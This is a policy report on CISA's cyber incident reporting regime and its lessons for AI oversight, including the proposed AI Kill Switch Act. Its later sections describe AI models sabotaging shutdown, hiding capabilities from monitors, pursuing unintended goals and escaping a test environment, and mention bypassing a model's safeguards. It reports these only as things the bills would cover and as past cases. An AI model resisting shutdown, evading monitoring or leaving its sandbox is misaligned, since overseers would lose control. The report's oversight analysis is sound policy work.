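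President Trump signed another stopgap on 2 September that keeps the law in force until 11 December 2026. In November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep a provision in the House's defense bill that would extend the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long extension. He wants it to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported.

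None of this removes CIRCIA's protections, which are in section 681e of Title 6. Congress enacted that section separately in 2022, without an expiry date. The 2015 Act's expiry date is in section 1510(a), the only text that the February extension changed, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

Section 681e refers to the 2015 law twice, for its list of offenses and for its privacy procedures. Courts usually treat a reference to a specific section as adopting the text as it stood when the reference was enacted, so both references would probably survive another lapse of the 2015 law. Companies would lose protection when they warn each other directly, which CIRCIA has never provided.

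The lapse seems to have done limited damage to sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change," though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) also found that sharing continued while companies reassessed the risks. Daniel's evidence comes mainly from companies that had already joined a group to share data, which were the least likely to stop.

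A lapse in protection would be worse under a mandatory rule than under voluntary sharing, because a company couldn't respond by ending its reports. It would probably report as little as possible, and it would have to worry about its earlier reports, which the agency would still hold.

So far the expiry date has led to three short extensions, but not to the updates that are the usual argument for having one. It also gave one senator a chance to bargain over a different subject. Daniel wants the law updated, including with a definition that covers distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. An AI reporting law could require Congress to review it every few years without putting the protections at risk. If the duty to report had to expire, the protections should still cover everything the agency had already received.

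### Whether CISA can keep secrets

Legal protections do little to prevent the theft of reported information. When town hall participants warned CISA about gathering companies' system designs and unrepaired weaknesses in one place, the agency acknowledged the danger and invited suggestions for reducing the information it requests. Covington thinks CISA may be willing to require less information, partly because shorter reports would also arrive sooner.

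CIRCIA requires CISA to protect the reports at least as well as federal standards require for "moderate impact" systems, where a breach could do serious harm. The next level, "high impact", is for systems where the harm could be severe or catastrophic. Moderate is probably right for one company's report, but a collection of reports from thousands of power companies, hospitals and pipelines could be far more useful to an attacker. CISA is free to choose the higher level.

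An intruder has already broken into a CISA system that held such information. High-risk chemical facilities used CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool to describe their chemicals, weaknesses and site security plans. An intruder targeted the tool from 23 to 26 January 2024, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. The intruder got in through an Ivanti remote-access device and installed a web shell, a program that lets someone run commands on a machine remotely. ITPro's *CISA forced to take its own systems offline following Ivanti alert* noted that CISA had warned other organizations about the risk from Ivanti products.

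CISA told the people affected in a letter that it found the activity on 26 January and immediately took the system offline. Its investigation, which CISA (2024) also describes, found no evidence that anyone had copied data, and no access beyond the Ivanti device. But CISA could not rule out that the intruder had seen the facilities' security plans and personal details of people whom the facilities had submitted for vetting. For some foreign nationals, those details included passport numbers. CISA told The Record that the number of people and organizations at risk made this a "major incident" under federal law.

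The facilities received CISA's notification letter on 20 June, almost five months after the discovery. Identifying everyone affected takes time, but a facility could have used an early warning to change its security plan. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* says the requirement to submit assessments ended in July 2023, yet when the system was attacked six months later, it still held information that companies had been legally required to provide.

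In the other failure, a contractor copied CISA's own passwords to a personal page on the code-sharing website GitHub, where they remained public for almost six months. *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the 844 megabytes of files included administrator credentials for three government cloud servers. A security firm that found the files had trouble reaching anyone at CISA and turned to Krebs, a journalist, who alerted the agency in May 2026. CISA then took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys and many of the other credentials.

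In its public account of the leak, CISA admitted that it had no prepared plan for this kind of incident and that passwords should never have been in its code repositories. Its logs showed that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own systems, and it found that no customer or mission data was exposed. Senator Maggie Hassan asked for a classified briefing. Biometric Update's *GitHub leak exposed CISA, DHS GovCloud keys, internal credentials* called the optics "especially damaging" for an agency that tells others how to protect themselves.

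Both cases show that CISA can make the mistakes it warns others about, and in both CISA itself judged how much harm had been done. Neither proves that CISA has lost a company's secrets, or shows that Commerce or another department would do better. The sensible lesson for any agency is to collect less information and to delete it when the reason for collecting it ends.

### What a compute report would give away

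A compute report would tell a thief where a developer's clusters are, how powerful they are and what the developer plans to train on them. The locations are the least secret of these facts, because a large data center needs building permits and a very large electricity connection. The plans are more valuable. Suppose a stolen report showed that a developer would use 200,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 percent of that speed. A rival could calculate the size of the run:

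200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) = about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

A rival that obtained a developer's report would know roughly how large the developer's next model was and when its main training would end. That information would lose most of its value once the model came out. A description of how the developer guards its model weights could remain useful to a foreign intelligence service for years, especially if it listed weaknesses.

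Anonymization would give AI developers little protection. CISA can conceal which of thousands of hospitals reported an incident, but if only 15 AI companies reported, a warning about "a developer training a model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP" might identify the company to everyone in the industry. The agency would have to leave out the amount of compute, the dates and the site, and perhaps delay the warning.

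AI reports would be easier to guard than cyber incident reports because there would be fewer of them. Fifteen companies filing every quarter would send 60 reports a year, and a few officials with security clearances could read them on computers not connected to the internet. CISA can't do that with more than 200,000 incident reports, which it must make available to other agencies within 24 hours. Officials could also inspect the most sensitive material, such as plans for protecting model weights, at the developer's office and leave it there, so that the government would have no central file of those plans that someone could steal.

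Congress would have to write new protections for the information AI developers report. CIRCIA's protections cover reports of cyber incidents and ransom payments, so they would not cover a report about a training run just because DHS received it. Copying them unchanged would also be a problem, because they limit the purposes for which the government may use a report. If an official wanted to examine a planned model that could help someone build a biological weapon, none of CIRCIA's permitted purposes would clearly apply unless there was already a specific threat or a cybersecurity reason. An AI law would need to add a purpose such as assessing and reducing the risks of large models.

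### Candor and the power to act

CIRCIA can bar regulatory use of reports and still serve its purpose because the reporting company is normally a victim and CISA's main task is to warn others. With a training run, the danger may come from the company that files the report, and warning other developers would not make the run any safer. An agency overseeing AI therefore has to be able to act on the reports it receives.

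Companies would answer that they will put less in their reports if the government can punish them for what they disclose. No company has yet had to file under CIRCIA, so the law's bar on regulatory use of reports is untested. The closest evidence comes from the lapses of the 2015 law, when sharing continued without its protections. This suggests companies may exaggerate how much they depend on legal protection. But the longer lapse lasted only six weeks, and many companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections.

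The risk that a developer will be less candid also depends on what the agency asks. If a developer hides 50,000 chips, its cloud provider's records may contradict it, so it has a reason to count honestly even if the agency can use the report to penalize it. But if a model behaves badly in an internal test, people outside the company may not know. The developer could describe the result vaguely, or avoid running the test so that it has nothing to report. Protection is most useful for facts that only the developer knows, provided that the rule also requires the tests.

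Copying the word "solely" into an AI law would make the bar on using reports for enforcement much broader than it is in CIRCIA. Regulators can often learn of a cyberattack without the victim's report, but they would seldom have another source for a developer's test results. If they couldn't use the report, they often couldn't act. A developer might even put every embarrassing fact in its report to protect itself from enforcement.

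### Three ways to write the AI rule

Suppose a developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP honestly reports that only a software filter will separate its test machines from the internet. An official who reads the report thinks an AI agent could get past the filter. The official's options then depend on how Congress writes the law.

**Confidential intake only.** The official could call the developer and recommend a better barrier. The agency could also warn other developers and use the information when it wrote general rules. If the developer refused to change anything, the agency could do nothing more with the report. The agency would know more about AI development than it does now, and companies would have little reason to hide things. But the government could learn of a danger and have no legal power to stop it. This design would suit an agency whose job was to inform Congress and prepare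 defenses, but it would be a poor basis for oversight.

**Safety orders but no penalties.** The agency could order the developer to improve the barrier before testing began, but could not fine it for planning a weak one. Congress would have to expressly authorize such orders, because permission to use a report does not include the power to issue them. It would also have to specify in the statute how serious a risk must be to justify an order, how long an order lasts, and how quickly a developer can challenge it in court.

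This design protects candor less than its name suggests, because an order can cost more than a fine. If the agency stopped work on a cluster of 200,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip was worth an assumed $2 an hour, the lost computing time alone would be worth:

200,000 × $2 × 720 hours = $288 million.

A developer facing that loss would think carefully about what it put in a report. The agency could reduce that fear by issuing the narrowest order that would work. Here it could require a better barrier for the tests and let the training run continue. It should order a full stop only for urgent dangers, and should have to justify that order to a judge within days. Developers would still face penalties for lying in a report or disobeying an order, because the protection would cover only what they honestly disclosed.

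Under **full regulatory use**, the agency could give the same order and also fine the developer if the weak filter broke a safety rule. It would not have to prove that it had learned the facts elsewhere. Governments already treat tax returns this way, requiring people to file them even though the authorities can use them to impose penalties. Tax authorities can check many of the figures against reports from employers and banks, and an AI agency could check reports about hardware in much the same way.

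If the agency fined developers over what they reported, it would have much less success with weaknesses that only the developer knew about. After the first fine, the developer's lawyers might replace a description of its filter with a statement that the company uses "appropriate technical controls." That could be true, but the agency would learn nothing from it. The agency would then need inspectors to find out what the developer used to volunteer.

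The best rule would probably protect some kinds of reported information more than others. The agency should have full use of reports about hardware and the size of training runs, because it can check them and their main purpose is to show who must comply. If a developer honestly reports test results or security weaknesses, the agency should be able to issue safety orders based on the report but not impose penalties. A developer should lose that protection if it discloses a problem only after the agency subpoenas the information, as a company can lose its protection under CIRCIA.

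CISA would be an awkward choice to issue those orders, because companies that now share information with it voluntarily might become more guarded if they saw it halt another company's work after reading a confidential report. Congress could have CISA receive the reports and let a separate office issue the orders. That office would need to see a worrying report within hours, since the largest clusters could finish a reportable training run in less than a week.

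## Enforcement powers and CISA's capacity to use them

Some companies will report late or not at all, however well the law protects what they disclose, so CIRCIA lets CISA demand information from them. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* describes the rule as the most significant expansion of CISA's authority since 2018. The new powers are useful only if CISA suspects that a report is missing and has the staff to pursue it.

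### From a request to contempt of court

The U.S. Code lays down four steps.

1. CISA's director needs a reason to believe that a covered entity had a reportable incident, or paid a ransom, and did not report it. The reason can come from news coverage or from anything the government already knows. The director may then ask the company for information.
2. If the company has not given an adequate answer after 72 hours, the director may issue a subpoena, a binding legal demand. It can require everything that should have been in the report.
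3. If the company ignores the subpoena, the director may ask the Attorney General to sue in a federal district court.
4. The court can order the company to comply and punish a refusal as contempt, typically with a fine that grows each day.

Only the director can issue a subpoena. Before using any enforcement power, the director must consider how hard the incident was to recognize and whether the company knew the reporting procedures. These powers do not apply to state, local or tribal governments, so CISA could not compel a city of 50,000 people to report, even though the 2024 proposal would require it to. CISA must publish the number of requests and subpoenas it issues each year, so outsiders can see whether it uses them.

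The statute sets no fine for a late or missing report and gives CISA no right to inspect a company's premises. A company could miss its deadline by six months, answer CISA's first request in full and pay nothing.

Filing a false report is riskier than filing nothing, which would first bring a letter from CISA asking what happened. A general federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly give a government agency false information on an important point. The 2024 proposal applies that law to reports and to the answers companies give CISA.

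Federal contractors risk a larger penalty because the government can bar them from future contracts. Frank Balonis of Kiteworks told Infosecurity Magazine that CISA could refer them to the officials who make those decisions. Emil Sayegh of CyberSheath thinks the Justice Department might "make an example of a few companies." That threat would matter to the 72,000 defense contractors the proposal would cover, but much less to a regional hospital or water utility.

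### A training run that nobody else can see

These steps would work badly against an AI developer that concealed a training run, because the agency would probably never take the first one. There would be no customers or other victims to report the run, so any suspicion would have to come from chip sales, rental records or an employee.

CIRCIA lets CISA subpoena only the company it suspects of failing to report. If an AI law copied this limit, the agency enforcing it could not compel a cloud company to show how many chips a suspected developer had rented. An AI law should allow subpoenas to cloud companies, data-center owners and chip sellers, and protect employees who report a hidden training run.

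The steps are also slow compared with the fastest training runs. Even if the agency sent its request when training began, the cluster of 500,000 chips described earlier would be more than halfway through a 10^26 run before the agency could issue a subpoena. A lawsuit would take far longer. The agency could still obtain the records afterwards, but it would be too late to ask about safety before the model existed.

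A fixed fine might not deter a large developer either. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 200,000 chips uses $400,000 of computing time an hour, so a $1 million fine would equal two and a half hours of the cluster's time. Some AI bills and state laws set fines for developers. The amount would have to grow with the delay or the size of the run to matter to the largest companies.

CIRCIA's powers look stronger against developers the government already knows. There are few of them, many want government contracts, and a large training run involves too many employees to keep secret easily. The agency could ask each developer about its large runs every quarter. Congress could go further and require every owner of a large cluster to file a signed statement each quarter, even if it planned no large run. BIS proposed requiring such statements only from companies that had recently had something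 to report. Under a general requirement, a company could hide a run only by making a false statement, which is already a crime.

### How many people CISA has left

CISA has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. It had about 3,300 employees that month and 2,389 in December 2025, MeriTalk reported. By August 2026, layoffs, resignations and other departures had reduced the number to about 2,200, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026).

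CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, plans to hire about 330 people. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin has said that the agency may need about 600 and that hiring them could take a year or more. Even with 600 more employees, CISA would have about 500 fewer than in January 2025. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, expects recruitment to be difficult because cybersecurity staff have watched officials push out their colleagues and criticize their work in public.

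Supporters of the cuts say CISA had strayed from its core work. Representative Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, praised its leadership for "doing more with less," Utility Dive reported. The effects on most programs are hard to judge from outside the agency. When Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for a review in August, they said little was known about the effects.

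GAO's *Chemical Security*, an audit published in September 2026, counted 214 active CISA employees assigned to the chemical sector in September 2024 and 52 a year later. CISA officials told the auditors that the agency could not maintain the same level of support for chemical companies. It had stopped most visits to individual plants and reduced its help with cyber incidents. If CISA has also cut back that help in other industries, a company that reports an attack may get little in return.

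Demand for CISA's help has meanwhile grown. During the war with Iran, CISA and the FBI have been helping utilities respond to cyberattacks in at least 12 states, according to Nextgov/FCW. The same experts would be useful for interpreting incident reports.

### The budget for 2027

The White House and both chambers of Congress have proposed different budgets for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

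| Proposal | Total for CISA | Staffing |
|---|---|---|
| White House, April | $2.49 billion | Cuts 867 positions, leaving 2,865 |
| House committee | About $2.9 billion | $31 million for critical hires |
| Senate, November | About $2.68 billion | More than $60 million for critical hires; at least 10 regional offices; a cybersecurity adviser for each state and territory |

The White House figures come from AFCEA, a professional association for defense and security technology, and the Senate figures from MeriTalk. The House total is the White House request plus the roughly $400 million committee increase reported by Nextgov/FCW.

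The White House's request would cut CISA's funding from the 2026 level by less than the roughly $386 million the White House describes. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) explains that the administration compared its request with a full year of stopgap funding because Congress had not yet passed DHS's 2026 budget. The Senate's proposal is about $77 million above the 2026 level, which implies that CISA received about $2.60 billion that year. If the totals cover the same accounts, the White House is asking for about $110 million less than that.

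The proposed 2,865 positions would also be about 665 more than the number of people CISA employed in August, so its most pressing problem is to fill the positions it has. Congress tried to address this in the January agreement on the 2026 budget, which gave CISA $20 million for critical hires and required it to keep "sufficient staff" for its legal duties, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). The agreement divided the money among five programs, including threat hunting and security advice but not incident reporting. It also didn't define "sufficient staff," so Congress would have trouble proving that CISA had broken the rule. The Senate's minimum number of regional offices and advisers for 2027 would be easier to check.

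### Money and systems for incident reports

CISA sought about $97.7 million for CIRCIA in fiscal 2024 and got $73.9 million, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *House-Senate budget agreement features $73.9 million for CISA incident reporting regime* (2024). It asked for $116 million for fiscal 2025. Jen Easterly, then its director, told House appropriators that CISA needed the staff and technology to make use of the reports (Easterly, 2024). Congress funded that year with a stopgap law that mostly continued earlier amounts, so CISA probably didn't get the full increase.

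The $116 million would have paid for 122 employees and software to track reports and CISA's dealings with companies, according to Potomac Officers Club's *CISA Requests $116M to Fund Cyber Incident Reporting Initiative*. CISA forecasts 210,525 reports from 2026 to 2033, or about 26,300 a year. If all 122 employees processed reports, each would handle about 216 a year, or roughly one per working day.

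That seems manageable as long as the forecast holds. But the power company that expected to file 600 reports a month would alone occupy 33 of those employees, and a few more companies that read the rule the same way could overwhelm the unit. Narrowing the definition of a reportable incident would help CISA's capacity as much as increasing its budget.

Little public evidence shows whether CISA's intake system is ready. Its updated reporting form shows that CISA can collect detailed reports, but mainly from federal agencies and those who report voluntarily. Under the rule, CISA would receive many more reports and have to pass each one on within 24 hours.

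The White House would also cut funding for CISA's Cyber Analytic and Data System by 55 percent, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The system combines threat data from across the agency. If CISA plans to use it to compare incident reports, the cut would weaken the analysis that justifies collecting them.

### Nearly two years without a confirmed director

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Easterly left in January 2025. Madhu Gottumukkala led it as acting director until February 2026, when Andersen replaced him. President Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, met opposition in the Senate, and the White House withdrew his nomination on 27 April. MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA* reports that the President chose Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, on 9 November.

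At his hearing ten days later, LoSapio would not say whether CISA needed more money or staff. He promised to look for gaps first and said he didn't "necessarily believe more money means more security," according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, then said he would place a hold on the nomination, which can delay a vote. A new Congress with a Democratic majority takes office in January, as CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* notes, so LoSapio has little time to be confirmed. CISA may well start enforcing its rule under an acting director.

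The vacancy matters for enforcement because only the director can issue subpoenas. An acting director can normally use the powers of the office, but federal law limits how long an acting official may serve. A company that received a subpoena late in a long vacancy could argue that the person who signed it lacked authority. Congress could avoid that problem in an AI law by letting the director delegate the power to a named senior official.

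CISA is also reorganizing. Its strategy of 26 October 2026 calls for a review of its main services to begin within 60 days and an implementation plan by 24 April 2027. If the rule takes effect in early 2027, CISA would be starting its largest regulatory program while still deciding which of its other services to keep.

### A partner that can issue subpoenas

Compulsory powers could make companies less open with CISA. A utility might stop asking CISA's advisers for help if it feared they would pass on evidence of an unreported attack. Yet CISA's experience with the chemical industry suggests that companies can trust an agency that regulates them.

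Chemical company representatives told GAO that their longtime contacts at CISA knew their plants well, and that companies could discuss weaknesses with them without fear of sanctions. For years CISA had the power to order corrections at those plants. When a fire from an illegal campfire reached one company's perimeter fence, its CISA contact coordinated police, firefighters and a neighboring railroad. The companies said their trust had declined because these experienced contacts left. After the cuts, companies no longer knew whom to call.

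GAO spoke to only six companies and three trade associations, and it cautions against generalizing from them. They may also view their former regulator more favorably now that it can't inspect them. Still, their account suggests that companies can accept enforcement from people they know and find helpful. If so, the loss of experienced staff is a problem for CISA's enforcement as well as its advisory work.

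The opposite risk is that CISA will be reluctant to use its powers. Each enforcement step is optional, and an official who needs a company's future cooperation has a reason not to subpoena it. Patience makes sense when a hospital is still recovering from an attack, but it would be harder to defend when an AI developer has had months to report a training run it planned itself.

The administration also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, the main forum in which CISA and industry talked. For nearly two decades the council had let infrastructure companies share sensitive information about risks with the government, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. CIRCIA names the council as a partner for explaining the reporting rule to companies. Smart Cities Dive reported that the council's abrupt end in March 2025 alarmed infrastructure operators.

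DHS launched a replacement called ANCHOR-CI on 1 July 2026. CISA manages it and appoints members from industry, trade associations and state and local government. It has councils for sectors, regions, industries and threats that affect several sectors, and public transparency laws do not apply to its key meetings, according to CyberScoop. Companies may speak more freely in closed meetings, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the regulated companies are shaping how CISA enforces its rule.

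Almost 16 months passed between the end of the old council and the start of its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, while CISA was revising the reporting rule. Companies could comment at the June town halls, but these were public and therefore a poor place to discuss unrepaired weaknesses. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Bob Kolasky, a former senior CISA official, said it was still an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on the earlier arrangements.

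Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, says ANCHOR-CI allows CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors. That might help settle which sector a frontier AI developer belongs to, but the developer would have to report only if it also met CIRCIA's other criteria.

### The chemical security program

CISA's former powers over chemical plants came from the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which DHS established in 2007. In some ways, the program is a closer precedent for AI oversight than CIRCIA. It covered about 3,200 high-risk facilities, which DHS chose from some 45,000 mainly by the amount and concentration of dangerous chemicals they held or planned to hold. A compute threshold for AI would work similarly.

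Each facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, in areas such as fences, access control and cybersecurity. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. GAO reports that inspectors found problems such as missing background checks and alarm systems that nobody monitored. The program also checked about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 who were on it.

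Congress let the program's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, so CISA could no longer identify high-risk facilities, inspect them or order improvements. It had been checking an average of 9,000 names a month against the watchlist, according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*. Companies cannot do these checks themselves because they have no access to the list. CISA kept many of its chemical specialists for more than a year after the program ended, then lost most of them in the 2025 cuts. The White House now wants to eliminate the program's 223 positions.

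GAO wanted to use the program's records to study the effects of the lapse but found that CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form. An AI agency should publish yearly figures on inspections and violations, so that Congress can judge whether its program worked even if the program later expires.

DHS has shown that it can inspect thousands of private sites for compliance with security rules. But much of that ability depended on people who have since left and on a law that Congress did not renew.

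### What CISA would need to handle compute reports

BIS expected companies to spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If officials spent twice that long checking them, the work would occupy five or six full-time employees. Inspections and investigations would require more, but the unit would still be much smaller than the 122-person staff CISA wanted for CIRCIA.

The difficulty would be finding people with the right knowledge. Suppose the developer in the earlier example understates its run as 8 × 10^25 FLOP by claiming that its 25,000 chips ran at only 32 percent of their maximum speed. Its internal records show a model that used 800 billion parameters for each token and trained on 21 trillion tokens. An official who knew the standard formula could calculate:

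6 × (8 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^13) = about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

The chips must have run at about 40 percent, and the developer should have reported the run. To confirm this, an official would have to read training logs, distinguish one run from several and recognize when a record was missing. Someone with experience of data centers would also need to check that the site had no more chips than the developer had declared.

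CISA has expertise in a related field, cybersecurity. Its network defense specialists could assess how a developer protects its model weights, and its regional advisers are used to visiting private companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants CISA to lead cybersecurity for a new AI infrastructure sector, partly because the agency already works with eight other sectors. Hayden told CyberScoop that he expects a turf war over any such role, since Commerce and the Treasury have done more to shape AI policy under this administration.

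There is less evidence that CISA could evaluate a training run. Some members of Congress have looked to other agencies for AI expertise. One House bill would have the Energy Department and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology set up centers for testing AI models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Another would give the NSA access to models before release, MeriTalk reports.

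CISA would also need secure storage and staff who use it properly. Developers might hesitate to send CISA their training plans after the intrusion into its chemical security system, and Gottumukkala gave them another reason while he was acting director. CBS News' *Trump nominee to lead nation's cyber agency removed from post* reported that he uploaded government documents marked "for official use only" to a public version of ChatGPT. The documents were sensitive but not classified, and automated alerts caught the uploads. Keeping the reports on isolated computers would help only if senior officials had to follow the same rules as other staff.

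The chemical program is a better model for verification than CIRCIA because its inspectors could compare a company's plan with the actual site. Congress would have to authorize similar visits to data centers, along with access to chip logs.

The BRIDGE AI Act, a bill by Representative Vince Fong (R-Calif.), would address the shortage of expertise. It would create a pilot program for CISA to bring in specialists in AI and other new technologies from national laboratories, federally funded research centers, universities and private companies, according to ExecutiveGov. The companion SECURE IT Act would write into law DHS's existing role, carried out through CISA, as the lead agency for the information technology sector. Neither bill would require developers to report training runs.

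A pilot could fill a unit of five or six people much faster than ordinary hiring could, and temporary posts might attract researchers who would never accept a permanent government salary. CISA can also pay bonuses to cybersecurity staff. The White House wants to cut that fund by $18 million and reserve it for employees with unusually high or unique qualifications, who could include AI specialists.

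However, temporary staff would leave with what they had learned, and some would come from the companies CISA was checking. An engineer on loan from one developer should not read a rival's training plans. CISA could have company engineers help design the methods for checking reports, but let only permanent staff and specialists from national laboratories or universities see the reports.

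## Proposals and state laws that send AI reports to homeland security agencies

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make large AI companies report to DHS when a model escapes human control. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would also require these companies to be able to shut down their models, and let DHS order a shutdown. CISA would write the rules.

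### What the Kill Switch Act would require

The bill covers a company that offers an AI system through a hosted service or a programming interface and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that sum buys 50 million chip-hours. Chips capable of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed, would perform

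(50 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (4 × 10^14) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The threshold is therefore a little below the usual 10^26. If cloud prices halved, the threshold would double to about 1.4 × 10^26 without any new law. This would slow the growth in the number of companies covered, but an efficiently trained model could more easily fall below the threshold.

A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a suspicious account and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing the model or moving users to an earlier version, because critical infrastructure might depend on the model.

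The company would have 15 days to report after becoming aware that a model had:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- behaved in an unintended way that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

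None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or "other structured testing." That exclusion could defeat much of the bill's purpose. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, days before Lieu introduced the bill, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. DHS could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing." Congress could settle the question by ending the exclusion as soon as a model reaches a system outside the test.

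The bill also leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. Lieu acknowledged this in an interview, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), and called such models a difficult problem because users can change them after release. He also said the bill would not slow companies' model development. It requires no information about a training run until a model has caused trouble.

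### Orders and penalties

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or stop systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill is narrower in one respect, because DHS could issue an order only after determining that a listed incident had occurred. The department would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, but the bill sets no expiration date for it.

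The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn its users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. DHS would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the request would fail if DHS did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill does not require the court to act quickly. A company could lose weeks of business under a mistaken order before a judge looked at the evidence.

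The maximum fine is $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for disobeying an order. At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 200,000 chips uses $9.6 million of computing time a day, about half the larger fine. CIRCIA has no fine for a missing report. The bill's subpoena power is also broader than CIRCIA's, which only covers the company that CISA suspects. During an investigation, CISA could also demand records from a cloud provider.

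The bill protects reports less than CIRCIA does. It exempts them from public records laws but does not bar their use in lawsuits or enforcement cases, and it does not preserve legal privilege. If a company reported its model's deception to DHS, a customer could quote the report in a lawsuit against the company. DHS would have to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, which gives companies some reason to be frank.

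### What the bill repeats from CIRCIA

Like CIRCIA, the bill has CISA decide by rule who must comply. It improves on CIRCIA by providing working definitions of the companies and systems it covers, so CISA would not have to start from a list of 16 sectors. CISA could still change those definitions substantially. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, a requirement that makes little sense unless CISA might lower the bill's threshold of $500 million in AI revenue. It could also extend the definitions to a laboratory that trains very large models but sells nothing, which the bill would not otherwise cover.

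The bill would fix the list of covered incidents in statute, and CISA could redefine only the covered companies and technology. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would also determine which incidents are covered, but the bill doesn't give it that task. A fixed list would spare CISA a repeat of its long dispute over what counts as a substantial cyber incident, although companies would still argue about what a model "intended" to conceal.

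The Kill Switch Act would give CISA much less time than CIRCIA did. CISA would have 90 days to issue its rules and would then have to reissue them every year. OIRA's review alone can take 90 days. In the 54 months CISA took to send its CIRCIA rule to the White House, the bill would have required it to issue rules five times. CISA could move faster with so few companies to consult, but nothing in its record suggests that it could meet this schedule. An interim rule would have made the first deadline more realistic, but the bill doesn't authorize one.

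If CISA missed its deadline, companies would not have to report incidents or maintain a shutdown capability until it issued the rule, because the bill imposes both duties through the rule. DHS's power to order a shutdown depends only on the statute, so it would exist from the first day. DHS could therefore order a company to stop a model before it had any assurance that the company could do so, or any reporting system for learning that something had gone wrong.

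### Two bills that choose Commerce

A month before he co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. That bill would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable incident has occurred. Commerce would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

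The bill covers attempts by a model to evade oversight and thefts of model weights. It also covers capabilities, so a developer would have to report that a model could materially help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, even if nobody had used it that way. The bill also covers near misses, in which only luck prevented harm. CIRCIA requires reports only of incidents that cause actual harm, so CISA would receive no comparable reports about cyberattacks.

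Moran's bill leaves even more of its scope for an agency to decide than CIRCIA did. It sets no threshold and would give Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks. But it copies CIRCIA's protections closely. Reports would keep their legal privilege, and nobody could use them as evidence against the developer. No government could use the information to regulate the developer, and the bill omits the word "solely," which limits the equivalent bar in CIRCIA. Agencies could still use a report to prevent a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. The bill gives Commerce no new power to stop a dangerous model, so Commerce would need to rely on another law to do that.

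The Commerce Department has already taken AI models offline in practice by using export controls, which were designed for another purpose. In June 2026 it restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, information that no reporting law had required anyone to provide. Roll Call reported that the company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until Commerce lifted the controls later that month.

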